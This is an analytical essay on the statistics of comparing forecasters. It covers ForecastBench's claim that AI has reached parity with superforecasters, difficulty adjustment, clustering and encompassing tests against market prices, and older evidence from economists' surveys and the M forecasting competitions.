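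The Pros' lead in Q2 2025, the largest result, would remain significant at the 5% level unless correlation made the variance more than five times as large. The narrow interval for spring 2026 is more sensitive to correlation. If correlation raised the variance by half, the interval would run from −5.7 to 3.2, and it would be even less certain which team was better.

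## Can forecasters be compared when they answered different questions?

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered questions for ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing AI and human forecasters. Two years later, the institute had not surveyed them again. AI systems enter new rounds every two weeks and forecast only future events, so the newest systems share no questions with the superforecasters. This makes a paired test impossible, because it averages score differences on shared questions. The institute instead corrects each score for the difficulty of the question, and its July 2026 claim that AI had likely reached parity with superforecasters depends on that correction.

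### Two types of question

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, chess ratings and counts of riots. One example is whether a measure of expected inflation would be higher in a year. For each dataset question, forecasters give separate probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

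The other half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. They come from prediction markets and forecasting sites like Polymarket and Metaculus, and each needs a single forecast. The leaderboard averages a forecaster's scores on each type of question separately and gives the two averages equal weight.

### The 2024 comparison

The original comparison did use shared questions. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, put the same 200 questions to language models, 500 members of the public and the 39 superforecasters. They scored the median forecast of each human group:

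| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.076–0.116 |
| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 | 0.101–0.141 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.099–0.146 |

The superforecasters beat both the public and Claude with p-values below 0.001, although the intervals overlap. If their scores had been uncorrelated with Claude's, the gap of 0.026 would have been only about 1.7 standard errors. The small p-value implies that the two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.7, so pairing them reduced the standard error enough to detect the gap.

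These results are based on 498 scores rather than 200, because most dataset questions produced four scores, at horizons from 7 to 180 days. For the market questions that had not resolved, Karger and colleagues measured each forecast's distance from the latest crowd forecast instead of from the outcome.

### How the adjustment works

Once forecasters answer different questions, a plain average rewards whoever got the easy ones. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future*, introduced a correction in October 2025. For dataset questions, it assumes that

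score = forecaster effect + question effect + random error,

and estimates all the effects together by least squares. The question effect measures difficulty.

Suppose the superforecasters answered questions 1 and 2, a newer model answered questions 3 and 4, and an older model answered all four:

| Question | Superforecasters | Older model | Newer model | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
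| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | – | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | – | 0.225 |
| 3 | – | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.060 |
| 4 | – | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.100 |
| Plain average | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.130 |
| Adjusted average | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | |

The superforecasters come out 0.02 ahead of the newer model when both are compared with the older model, even though the newer model looks twice as good on the plain averages. The superforecasters beat the older model by 0.03 on the questions they shared with it, while the newer model beat it by only 0.01. An adjusted average is the mean of a forecaster's scores after subtracting each question's difficulty, plus the mean difficulty of 0.13.

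This indirect comparison adds error. If each of the two comparisons with the older model has a standard error of 0.010, the comparison between the superforecasters and the newer model has a standard error of 0.014. Any change in the older model also distorts the result. Suppose its knowledge was out of date by the time it answered questions 3 and 4, which made its scores 0.03 worse. The newer model would then have beaten it only for that reason, and the superforecasters' true lead over the newer model would be 0.05 instead of 0.02.

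ForecastBench has many linking models, so random errors in any one of them matter little, but the training data of all of them becomes outdated. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code and data, that ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate question difficulty once the model is more than a year past the end of its training data. This limits the distortion from outdated models but doesn't remove it.

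Market questions on the main leaderboard need no linking models, because each has a market price. ForecastBench measures a question's difficulty by the squared error of that price on the day forecasts are due. By August 2026, 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered had resolved. Their Brier score on these was 0.0830, and subtracting the market's score of 0.1003 gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. An AI system that answered other questions is scored the same way, and the two adjusted scores can be compared if the market was equally good at forecasting both times. If the market became better at forecasting between 2024 and 2026, beating it by the same margin would require more skill in 2026, and the adjustment would underrate the newer systems.

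The leaderboard adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to the adjusted score and converts the sum to a Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines this index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made their forecasts two years earlier. The average difficulty had risen from about 0.056 to 0.077 as new questions resolved. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable.

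### Is a hard question equally hard for everyone?

The adjustment assumes that a difficult question worsens every forecaster's expected score by the same amount. Suppose instead that superforecasters beat a model by 0.04 on hard questions and tie with it on easy ones. On a set with equal numbers of hard and easy questions, they lead by 0.02. The adjustment would carry that lead over to a later set of only easy questions, where they would tie with the model.

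*An IRT forecasting model* uses a method from educational testing that lets questions differ in how well they separate good forecasters from bad ones, as well as in difficulty. ForecastBench's model has only the difficulty term.

Dominus checked the assumption on 423,396 forecasts of resolved market questions, grouping them by how far the market price was from 50%. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%. Scores relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the groups closest to and farthest from 50%. That is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market, so the assumption is false for the field as a whole. It is closer to true for good forecasters. Among the 90 entrants that were not clearly worse than the market, the difference was 0.013. Reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the full pool changed their adjusted score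 only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

He also found that when the market's Brier score rises by 0.1, the average forecaster's rises by only 0.067. That is weaker evidence, because anyone less confident than the market would show the same pattern. If the market's probability is 5% and a forecaster's is 20%, the market's score is 0.90 worse if the event happens than if it doesn't, while the forecaster's is only 0.60 worse, however hard the question was.

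These checks cover only market questions. The assumption is more doubtful for dataset questions, where a model that can look up long data series may gain most on the questions that people find hard.

The institute tested its method with simulations in which the true ranking was known. Dominus reports that the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores and 0.81 and 0.78 for two other relative scores. Some of the simulated forecasters got questions whose difficulty for the market was an unusually poor guide to their difficulty for the forecaster. The adjustment is clearly better than none, but a high rank correlation doesn't show that the method can separate forecasters of similar skill. In a field of ten, swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on down the list would still leave a correlation of 0.94.

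### The parity claim

In October 2025 the best language model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. By early 2026 the gap between the superforecasters and the best AI systems was 0.017. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds equated that gap to about a year of progress. Lightning Rod, a company that enters its own system, reported in the post *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the superforecasters still ranked first overall in early July.

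Later that month the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had "likely reached parity". It gave one-sided bootstrap p-values for the null hypothesis that a system is as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

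None of these values is enough to reject equality or to establish it. Even the smallest, 0.14, corresponds to a superforecaster lead of only about 1.1 standard errors. The important quantity is the largest gap that is still consistent with the data.

The institute's post does not give standard errors for the gaps, but Dominus's intervals for the adjusted market scores allow a rough estimate. They imply standard errors of about 0.0086 for the superforecasters and 0.0089 for Cassi. The two answered different questions, so their errors are roughly independent, and the gap between them on market questions has a standard error of about 0.012. Market questions make up half of the overall score, so they alone give the overall gap a standard error of about 0.006, and the dataset questions can only increase it.

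A p-value of 0.41 means the superforecasters' overall lead over Cassi is about a quarter of a standard error. The 95% interval runs from a lead of at least 0.011 for Cassi to a lead of at least 0.014 for the superforecasters, which is most of the gap that Bastani and colleagues equated to a year of progress. The interval is too wide to show that the two are within 0.01 of each other. If the superforecasters were better by 0.01, a one-sided test at the 5% level would have at best an even chance of detecting it.

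The large p-values for four systems are also not four separate confirmations, because all four systems are compared with the same superforecaster score, which depends heavily on 57 market questions from a single day. If the superforecasters were unlucky on those questions, every AI system looks closer to them than it is, and good luck would have the opposite effect.

The number of entrants also matters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent to one of the institute's surveys who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 entries. The leading entry's score is probably due partly to luck, although the best systems must be fairly close to the superforecasters for luck to put them ahead.

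### What clustering would do to the intervals

The institute's July post does not say whether its bootstrap resamples single questions or clusters. In 2024, Karger and colleagues treated questions as independent. They acknowledged that correlation within topics could make their tests overconfident, but thought this was unlikely to change their conclusions because the sources were varied. The *bootstrap* documentation for AI Prophet, another forecasting leaderboard, says that the code resamples either single markets or whole events, depending on the data it receives.

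The choice matters because many dataset scores come from the same question. The superforecasters' 521 dataset scores come from only about 110 questions, each scored at up to five horizons so far. One question asked, for each of several dates, whether a chess player's rating would be at least 1% higher than on 21 July 2024. A bad run of games soon after that day could settle most of the answers. Answers to different questions from the same source can also be correlated, as when share prices rise or fall together.

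The table shows how much such correlation would widen the interval around the superforecasters' overall score, assuming that adjusted scores vary equally on both types of question and, for the third row, that each of the five data sources supplied a fifth of the dataset scores:

| Correlation between adjusted scores | Effective number of dataset scores | Effective number of market scores | Increase in standard error |
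|---|---|---|---|
| None | 521 | 57 | – |
| 0.5 between horizons of the same dataset question | 183 | 57 | 9% |
| 0.1 between all dataset scores from the same source | 46 | 57 | 42% |
| 0.5 among ten market questions about the same event | 521 | 32 | 31% |

The repeated horizons add little uncertainty to the overall comparison. The 57 market questions have half the weight and contribute most of the uncertainty, so even a large loss of information from the dataset questions barely changes the total. Ten market questions about one election would add more uncertainty than all the repeated horizons.

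Clustering weakens the evidence for the superforecasters' lead in 2024, though the lead would remain significant at the 5% level even if correlation nearly tripled the variance. In 2026, clustering would make it even harder to reject equality. If the standard error were 42% larger, Google DeepMind's p-value would rise from 0.14 to 0.22. More systems would then count as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, but only because the estimates were less precise.

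Correlation is a bigger problem on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. A system appears on it after at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after the system enters. By then only the seven-day horizon has passed, so nearly all of those questions start and end on the same two dates, and one good week in the stock market could affect many of them. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard. The institute says its stability analysis suggests that these early results are robust. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026 and that three of them had dropped below by April.

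### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment sells forecasts by professional superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that AI cannot match them, but its objections still need answering. Its *Not So Fast* (July 2026) mainly objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a single snapshot of human performance from 2024. The institute concedes much of this. It cautions that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the evidence fits parity better than AI superiority.

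The superforecasters' 2024 score is still a fair estimate of their skill if they are as good now as they were then and the adjustment works. But superforecasters in 2026 can use much better AI tools, which the 2024 score cannot reflect. The July result therefore compares AI with superforecasters as they worked in 2024.

Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 survey understated superforecasters' ability, because they worked "largely alone", had too many questions and too little time, and could not keep updating their forecasts. The first point is only partly right, because about halfway through the nine-day survey Karger and colleagues moved the superforecasters into a group stage, where they could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question. Each question had at least three forecasters and about eight on average, whereas Good Judgment says it normally uses 16 or more.

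A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd was unfair. This complaint applies less to the leading systems of 2026, which also combine forecasts. xAI's first submission averaged eight forecasts from one model, and Cassi combines several models.

The choice of questions is harder to settle. Good Judgment points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, resemble dataset questions. Its clients, it says, mostly ask about novel situations with little data. It adds that developers can now prepare for the dataset questions, because their sources are public, and that some systems may largely copy market prices. The superforecasters also saw market prices. Even a perfect adjustment for difficulty would apply only to the kinds of questions ForecastBench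 asks.

Good Judgment's statistics need as much care as the institute's. In April it reported that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', 0.059 against 0.039. Both figures include the average difficulty that the leaderboard adds back. With August's higher average, the same gap of 0.020 would have made the AI's error only a third larger. Good Judgment's July post also says that Metaculus's professional forecasters lead AI "by a large margin", but that was no longer true in either 2026 season of Metaculus's contest.

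Giving new systems old questions avoids the adjustment. *AIA Forecaster* did this with two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved and reported a result statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system's Brier score was 0.108 and the superforecasters' was 0.111. Leaked answers are again a risk, and 1.65% of the search results leaked information. If leaks affected the same share of questions and lowered the Brier score on those questions to zero, they would account for about 0.002 of the 0.003 lead. The share of questions affected could be higher, since a system may read several search results for each forecast.

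New human forecasts on new questions would avoid both problems. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment expects that the round would only "reset the clock" if it follows the same design.

If all forecasters answered the same questions, no adjustment would be needed, but a small round would still leave a wide interval. The 2024 set had 90 market questions. On those that have resolved, the per-question difference between the superforecasters' score and the market's has a standard deviation of about 0.065. If the difference between the superforecasters and a leading AI system varies as much, detecting a gap of 0.01 with 80% power would take about 330 independent market questions.

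## Does an accurate forecaster add anything to the market price?

A program that copies the market price on every question scores exactly as well as the market. Another program might get the same average score through its own research, by beating the market on some questions and losing to it on others. A test of equal predictive accuracy can't distinguish the two programs, but only the second could help someone who already knows the price.

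Copying is easy on ForecastBench because its market questions come with a recent price. The benchmark runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without this price, and Dominus compared the results. Without the price, the models typically scored 51.5 on the Brier Index, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so on average their adjustments made the forecasts less accurate.

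### The encompassing test

Economists test for added information with a regression. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, used it to compare forecasts of American economic growth. For a market price m, a model's forecast f and an outcome y (1 or 0), the regression is

y = α + β₁m + β₂f + error.

If β₂ is zero, the model's forecast adds nothing to the price, and economists say the price "encompasses" the forecast. If both coefficients differ from zero, each forecast contains information the other lacks.

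A much less accurate forecaster can pass this test. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of event:

| True probability | Market price | Model's forecast | Market + model − 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| 70% | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| 10% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Expected Brier score | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The model scores barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, and a Diebold–Mariano test on enough questions would find it significantly worse than the market. But the model uses information that the market price doesn't reflect, and that information moves the probability by ten points either way. With enough data, the regression gives both forecasts a weight of 1 and sets the constant to −0.5, which recovers the true probability every time.

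These weights add up to 2. Many analysts force the weights to add up to 1, so that the combination is an average of the two forecasts. If the model gets weight w, the combination's Brier score is

(1 − w)B_m + wB_f − w(1 − w)D,

where B_m and B_f are the two Brier scores and D is the mean squared gap between the forecasts. The best weight is

w = 1/2 − (B_f − B_m)/(2D),

and it improves on the market's score by w²D. A model therefore deserves some weight whenever it trails the market by less than D. A model that is as accurate as the market but disagrees with it gets half the weight, while for a copier D is zero and there is nothing to gain.

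In the example D is 0.10, so w is only 0.1 and the combination scores 0.159. Forcing the weights to add up to 1 hides most of the information in the model's forecasts. It can also produce the opposite error, because if market prices are too extreme, a model that simply moves them towards 50% will get weight without adding any new information. In *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, Clements and Harvey (2006) compared several versions of the test and favoured the unrestricted regression.

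The usual significance test for a regression coefficient is unreliable here because it can fail when forecast errors are not normally distributed (Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, 1998, *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*), and the errors of yes-or-no forecasts never are. If the weights add up to 1, one can instead calculate (y − m)(f − m) for each question and apply a Diebold–Mariano test to the average. This product is positive when the outcome and the model's forecast are on the same side of the market price. Clements and Harvey adapt this approach to the unrestricted regression, where the weights need not add up to 1, by first removing the part of y and f that the price predicts.

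When two forecasts are nearly identical, the regression can't reliably divide the weight between them. Fair and Shiller had this problem with two commercial forecasters, neither of which was significant when the regression included both. They also explain why a useful forecast can get a negative weight. Suppose only a third of the people in a survey have taken account of some news, and an older forecast omits it. The best combination is three times the survey's forecast minus twice the older one, which gives the news its full weight.

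### ForecastBench entries against the market

In August 2026 Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market, using the difference in Brier score on each resolved market question. With the false discovery rate controlled at 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

Two forecasters passed a test that was not corrected for multiple comparisons. Cassi's system led the market by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040, p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median forecast led by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035, p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before his analysis. His argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out for its high score on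 largely the same questions, so any luck that raised that score also lowered the p-value.

Both results are also sensitive to correlation between questions, because Dominus's bootstrap resamples single questions. The superforecasters' interval would include zero if their standard error were 10% larger, and Cassi's would if its standard error were about a third larger. Ten correlated questions about one event, as in the earlier example, would raise the superforecasters' standard error by a third.

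The market also had an advantage over most entries, because Dominus compares forecasts with the price on the day they were due, while the price supplied with each question was ten days older. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. An entry that copied the supplied price would therefore trail by about 0.008, and some of the 442 may have lost only because the market price was newer. Dominus also counted how many of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than copying the price would have, without testing for significance. The count was 239 for the newer price and 204 for the older one, so the choice of price matters, but most entries did no better than either.

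This is still a comparison of accuracy. Like the model in the worked example, an entry can be clearly less accurate than the market and still contain information that the market price lacks.

### Measuring what forecasters add

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) tries to measure added information directly, using 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Vaticinus Research also develops forecasting systems.

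Subtracting the market's score from every entrant's score provably cannot change a ranking. If all entrants answer the same questions, the market's average score is a single number, and subtracting it moves every entrant by the same amount. If they answer different questions, a difficulty adjustment that estimates an effect for each question absorbs the market's score and leaves the adjusted ranking unchanged. In the July 2024 round, the top entry among 130 model configurations was a version of GPT-4o that had been given the market price. It scored 0.100 and the price scored 0.069, where lower is better, so a ranking by "edge over the market" would still have put this model first even though its forecasts were less accurate than the price it was given.

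Encompassing weights could in principle give a different ranking, but they are too noisy to rank models reliably. Vaticinus Research split each round's questions into random halves and ranked the models on each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.87 for Brier scores and only 0.22 for encompassing weights.

The authors therefore estimate added information for whole groups of forecasters. They predict the outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the forecast together, and measure how much the average log score improves. Adding any predictor improves this score by about 1/(2N) on N questions just by chance, so they subtract that amount.

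The remaining gain averaged 0.0012 for the models, about as much as learning that an event priced at 50% has a 52% chance. The models' gain did not grow between 2024 and 2026. For 23 superforecasters, the gain was 0.091, equivalent to learning that the same event has a 71% chance.

The human figure comes from a single round with 56 resolved market questions. When Vaticinus Research compared both groups on those questions, the superforecasters' advantage was 0.087, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.177. The paper's claim that humans add about 75 times as much as models is even less certain, because the ratio's denominator is close to zero.

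The age of the price may also explain part of the human advantage. On almost the same questions, Vaticinus Research reports Brier scores of 0.087 for the superforecasters' median and 0.131 for the market, while Dominus reports 0.083 and 0.100. The most likely reason for the difference in the market's scores is that Vaticinus Research used the older price. If so, some of the information the superforecasters seemed to add was news that the market price also reflected by the time forecasts were due. Superforecasters could follow that news or look up the current price, while most of ForecastBench's own models had no search tools. Some of the human gain may also come from correcting known biases in market prices, as the authors acknowledge.

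Systems entered by outside teams, many of which do their own research, added 0.004 on average. That is more than ForecastBench's own models added, but nearly all of it came from one round.

### Evidence that AI forecasts help

*AIA Forecaster* reports a larger contribution. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, its system had a Brier score of 0.126 against the market's 0.111. The best weighted average of the two gave the system a weight of 0.33, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.47, and scored 0.106. The formula above gives that score if the system's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points.

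The 1,610 questions come from 322 markets, each forecast on five dates. If the bootstrap treated the dates as independent when they were almost perfectly correlated, the true interval would be more than twice as wide and would include zero. The system also searched for news after the outcomes were known, and a leaked answer would count in this test as information that the market lacked. The system's developers estimated that 1.65% of search results contained leaks. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, repeated searches after questions had settled and found later information in between 17% and 27% of the results, even with the date filters of three commercial search services. In a test on markets that were still open when the forecasts were made, so that nothing could leak, the AIA system scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, but only 64 of those markets had since closed, too few to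 show a difference.

Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on questions from the betting exchange Kalshi, is the main evidence that models can match the market. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) scored models on 1,367 events, and GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 against the market's 0.187. The gap is about 0.7 standard errors if the two scores are unrelated, though a paired test could be more precise. Some models beat the market long before the outcome. Yang and colleagues left out forecasts made less than three hours before the outcome, when the market was strongest.

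The models in Prophet Arena saw the market price, so a score close to the market's is weak evidence of independent knowledge. GPT-5's probabilities matched observed frequencies better than the prices did, so part of its small lead over the market could come from correcting the prices. Betting a dollar on each market according to GPT-5's forecasts returned 94 cents on average. About three quarters of the events were sports.

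*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that combining a model's forecast with the market price improved predictions of which words executives would use on earnings calls. These markets are narrow, and the relevant evidence is mostly text.

### When models cannot see the price

Tao and colleagues ran the most recent test, on 144 questions from September 2026. They recorded search results while the questions were open and removed any that showed the market price. Five models then forecast from the same results. Their Brier scores on the last forecast before each event ranged from 0.208 to 0.244, and the market scored 0.176. Across all forecast dates, every model was significantly worse than the market.

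The models came within 0.004 of the market on standard sports bets, and almost all of the gap came from other questions. The gap arose mainly because the searches missed public information. In one case, every search service returned projections that an album would sell at most 46,000 units in its first week. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models without any news from after their training data ended, and the models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times those of market prices from the same date.

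Combining forecasts did not help in ForecastGym either. Tao and colleagues averaged the forecasts of four models and mixed the result with the market price. The mix scored 0.189 when the models had half the weight and 0.179 when they had a fifth, which was still slightly worse than the market alone. By the formula above, the best weight for the models would have been slightly negative. None of the trading strategies they tried made a significant profit.

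With 144 questions, this result doesn't rule out a small contribution from the models. The mixture that gave them a fifth of the weight fell short by 0.003, which by a rough calculation is about one standard error. The weights in these mixtures must also add up to 1, so the mixtures could miss information that the unrestricted regression would find.

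## How often do rankings of human and statistical forecasters survive testing?

Economists argued about whether forecasters' rankings reflect skill before anyone ranked AI systems. In 1987 Herman Stekler compared 24 organisations by adding up the ranks they had earned for forecasts of the American economy from 1977 to 1982. In "All Forecasters are Equal" (1990), Roy Batchelor corrected an error in Stekler's formula and found no significant differences in how well the organisations forecast output or inflation, even at the 10% level.

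The test used 24 forecasters and six years of data, so it could easily have missed real differences. Later studies used far more data, but their conclusions seem to conflict. Some suggest that economists are almost equally skilled, while others find that the winners of forecasting tournaments keep winning.

### Shuffling the economists' errors

D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, studied the same question using forecasts from 309 members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2009. They divided each squared error by the average squared error for that quarter, to avoid penalising anyone for forecasting in a hard quarter, and averaged the results for each person. An average forecaster scores about 1, and lower is better.

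To see what luck alone would produce, they shuffled the errors among the people who had forecast in the same quarter, recalculated every score, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows their results for GDP growth in the current quarter, with the middle 90% of the shuffled results in brackets:

| Position | All 309 forecasters | Those with at least ten forecasts | The best 80% of those |
|---|---|---|---|
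| Best | 0.016 (0.000–0.025) | 0.321 (0.255–0.482) | 0.405 (0.320–0.560) |
| Top 5% | 0.249 (0.156–0.326) | 0.503 (0.531–0.632) | 0.591 (0.589–0.693) |
| Top 25% | 0.578 (0.632–0.710) | 0.655 (0.756–0.817) | 0.728 (0.805–0.863) |
| Median | 0.792 (0.866–0.927) | 0.825 (0.921–0.976) | 0.935 (0.949–0.997) |
| Worst | 21.5 (3.7–15.8) | 6.7 (2.0–3.4) | 2.2 (1.6–2.5) |

The best score among all 309 forecasters is unremarkable, because someone who makes only two forecasts can score close to zero by luck. Among people with at least ten forecasts, the best forecasters of current GDP and of inflation a year ahead were still within the range of luck. The best forecasters of current inflation and of GDP a year ahead were only just outside it.

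The worst forecasters of current GDP and inflation were far worse than luck could explain. Shuffling spreads their large errors over everyone, which makes most real forecasters look better than their shuffled counterparts. D'Agostino and colleagues therefore removed the worst fifth and reran the test. They found little difference among the rest and concluded that most participants have about equal ability.

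Their figures suggest that forecasters may differ more than that. Even without the worst fifth, the score at the top 25% mark was better than the shuffled range for all four types of forecast (GDP and inflation, now and a year ahead). The scores of the middle half of forecasters also covered a range roughly 30–50% wider than in the shuffled data.

Two biases affect this comparison. Removing the worst scorers also removes some who were merely unlucky, which makes the others look more alike than they are. Shuffling makes them look more different than they are because it breaks up runs of luck, such as when an optimist may do well every quarter of a three-year boom. The study therefore shows that the very best economists are hard to tell from lucky ones, but not that the other 80% are equally skilled.

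### Beating the average of one's peers

Someone choosing which economist to trust can also ignore them all and use their average forecast. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020), in *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, tested whether any firm in Bloomberg's survey of economists could beat that average. They also compared the firms with a simple statistical model that predicts each variable from its own last value. For 11 monthly variables, such as unemployment and house sales, there were 1,001 combinations of firm and variable. The corrected rows use a bootstrap that allows for the number of comparisons:

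| Benchmark and test | Significantly better than the benchmark | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model, separate Diebold–Mariano tests | 512 | 13 |
| Statistical model, corrected | 49 | 0 |
| Peer average, separate Diebold–Mariano tests | 20 | 330 |
| Peer average, corrected | 1 | 6 |
| Peer average, corrected, at least 25 forecasts each | 0 | 11 |

The economists clearly have skill, since many beat the statistical model even after the correction. The evidence that some are better than the peer average is much weaker. If every firm were as good as the average, separate tests at the 5% level would find about 50 firms better by luck, but they found only 20. Only the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board still beat the average after the correction, in forecasting employment growth. The board had contributed forecasts only in 2005, and it no longer qualified when Qu and colleagues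 required at least 25 forecasts.

The peer average is hard to beat because averaging cancels some of the individual errors. For most variables, the typical firm's mean squared error was 10–30% higher than that of the average forecast, so even the best firm in the survey could fail to beat the average. If the typical firm's error were 20% higher, for example, a firm whose error was 10% lower than the typical firm's would still be 8% worse than the average (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08).

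For the same reason, a firm that loses to the average may be no worse than its peers. Averaged over the monthly variables, 36 of 121 firms were significantly worse than the peer average and none was significantly better. These results give good reason to use the average, but they are weak evidence about how the firms compare with one another. Qu and colleagues decided against using the model confidence set, which compares forecasters directly, because the firms it kept might only be less bad than those it removed.

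They also looked for firms that did well in a particular year. After correction, the only firms that beat the average in any of the 17 years were Commerzbank in 2018 and JP Morgan in 2019.

### Statistical methods in the M competitions

The M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, compare forecasting methods on large collections of data. The third, M3, used 3,003 time series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*. Its organisers drew their conclusions from average errors without testing them. In *The M3 Competition*, Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005) later tested each method against the best one and against the mean of all the methods.

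Much of the M3 ranking survived testing by Koning and colleagues, who found that some methods were significantly more accurate than others. They also confirmed that complex methods were no more accurate than simple ones. But they found that M3's results did not prove another of its well-known conclusions, that a combination of methods is more accurate than the methods it combines.

Armstrong (2007) used this reanalysis to argue that significance tests harm scientific progress even when researchers do them properly. His worry is reasonable if readers take "not proved" to mean "false" and stop combining forecasts, even though combining them worked well in the Bloomberg survey.

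Comparisons with the best method often use ranks instead of average errors. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) ranks the models on each series, averages each model's ranks and puts an interval around each average, as the later M5 competition did when presenting its results. With 24 methods and 3,003 independent series, two average ranks would have to differ by about 0.7 places for the gap to be significant. The real threshold is higher because series that share economic shocks carry less information than independent ones.

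Ranks prevent one unusual series from deciding the result, but they also hide very large errors. D'Agostino and colleagues criticise Stekler's rank totals for this reason, since few people would hire a forecaster who usually does well but sometimes makes terrible errors.

M5 asked for forecasts of retail sales. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, checked how well its ranking would hold up on similar products. They split the 30,490 product series at random into halves, ranked the leading methods on each half, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, averaged over 76 splits:

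| Methods compared | Official measure | Average over all series, scaled but not weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 10 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Top 20 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Top 50 | 0.56 | 0.99 |

With a correlation of 0.29, a pair of top-five methods keeps the same order in both halves only about 60% of the time. The official measure is unstable because a few series effectively determine the ranking. It gives equal weight to 12 levels of aggregation, from single products up to total sales, so the one series for total sales counts as much as all 30,490 product series together. The measure also gives more weight to products that bring in more money.

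The official figures are probably somewhat too low. Hewamalage and colleagues picked the top five by their results on both halves together, so a method that did poorly on one half was included only if it did very well on the other. The figures near 1 may be too high as a guide to the future, because both halves cover the same dates and a method that happened to suit those weeks would do well in both.

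M6, the next competition, had a forecasting contest and an investment contest on the same 100 shares and funds. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports that 38 of 163 teams forecast better than a simple benchmark over the year, and that three did so in all 12 months. If each team had an even chance each month and the months were independent, a team would win all 12 with probability 1/4,096, so luck would produce only 0.04 such teams on average. In the investment contest, no team beat the benchmark every month, and one beat it in 11 months. That record is unremarkable, because luck alone would produce about 0.5 teams with 11 or more wins on average.

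Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether all the teams had the same expected Sharpe ratio, which is return divided by volatility. A standard test worked well in simulations with five teams, but with 163 equally good teams it rejected equality every time instead of 5% of the time. It failed because it had to estimate the correlations between all the teams from one year of daily returns. Staněk replaced the test's threshold with one from a bootstrap that reverses each team's bets in randomly chosen months, which reduced the false-positive rate to 5.5%. On the real results, the corrected test gave a p-value of 0.926, so it found no evidence that the teams' expected Sharpe ratios differed.

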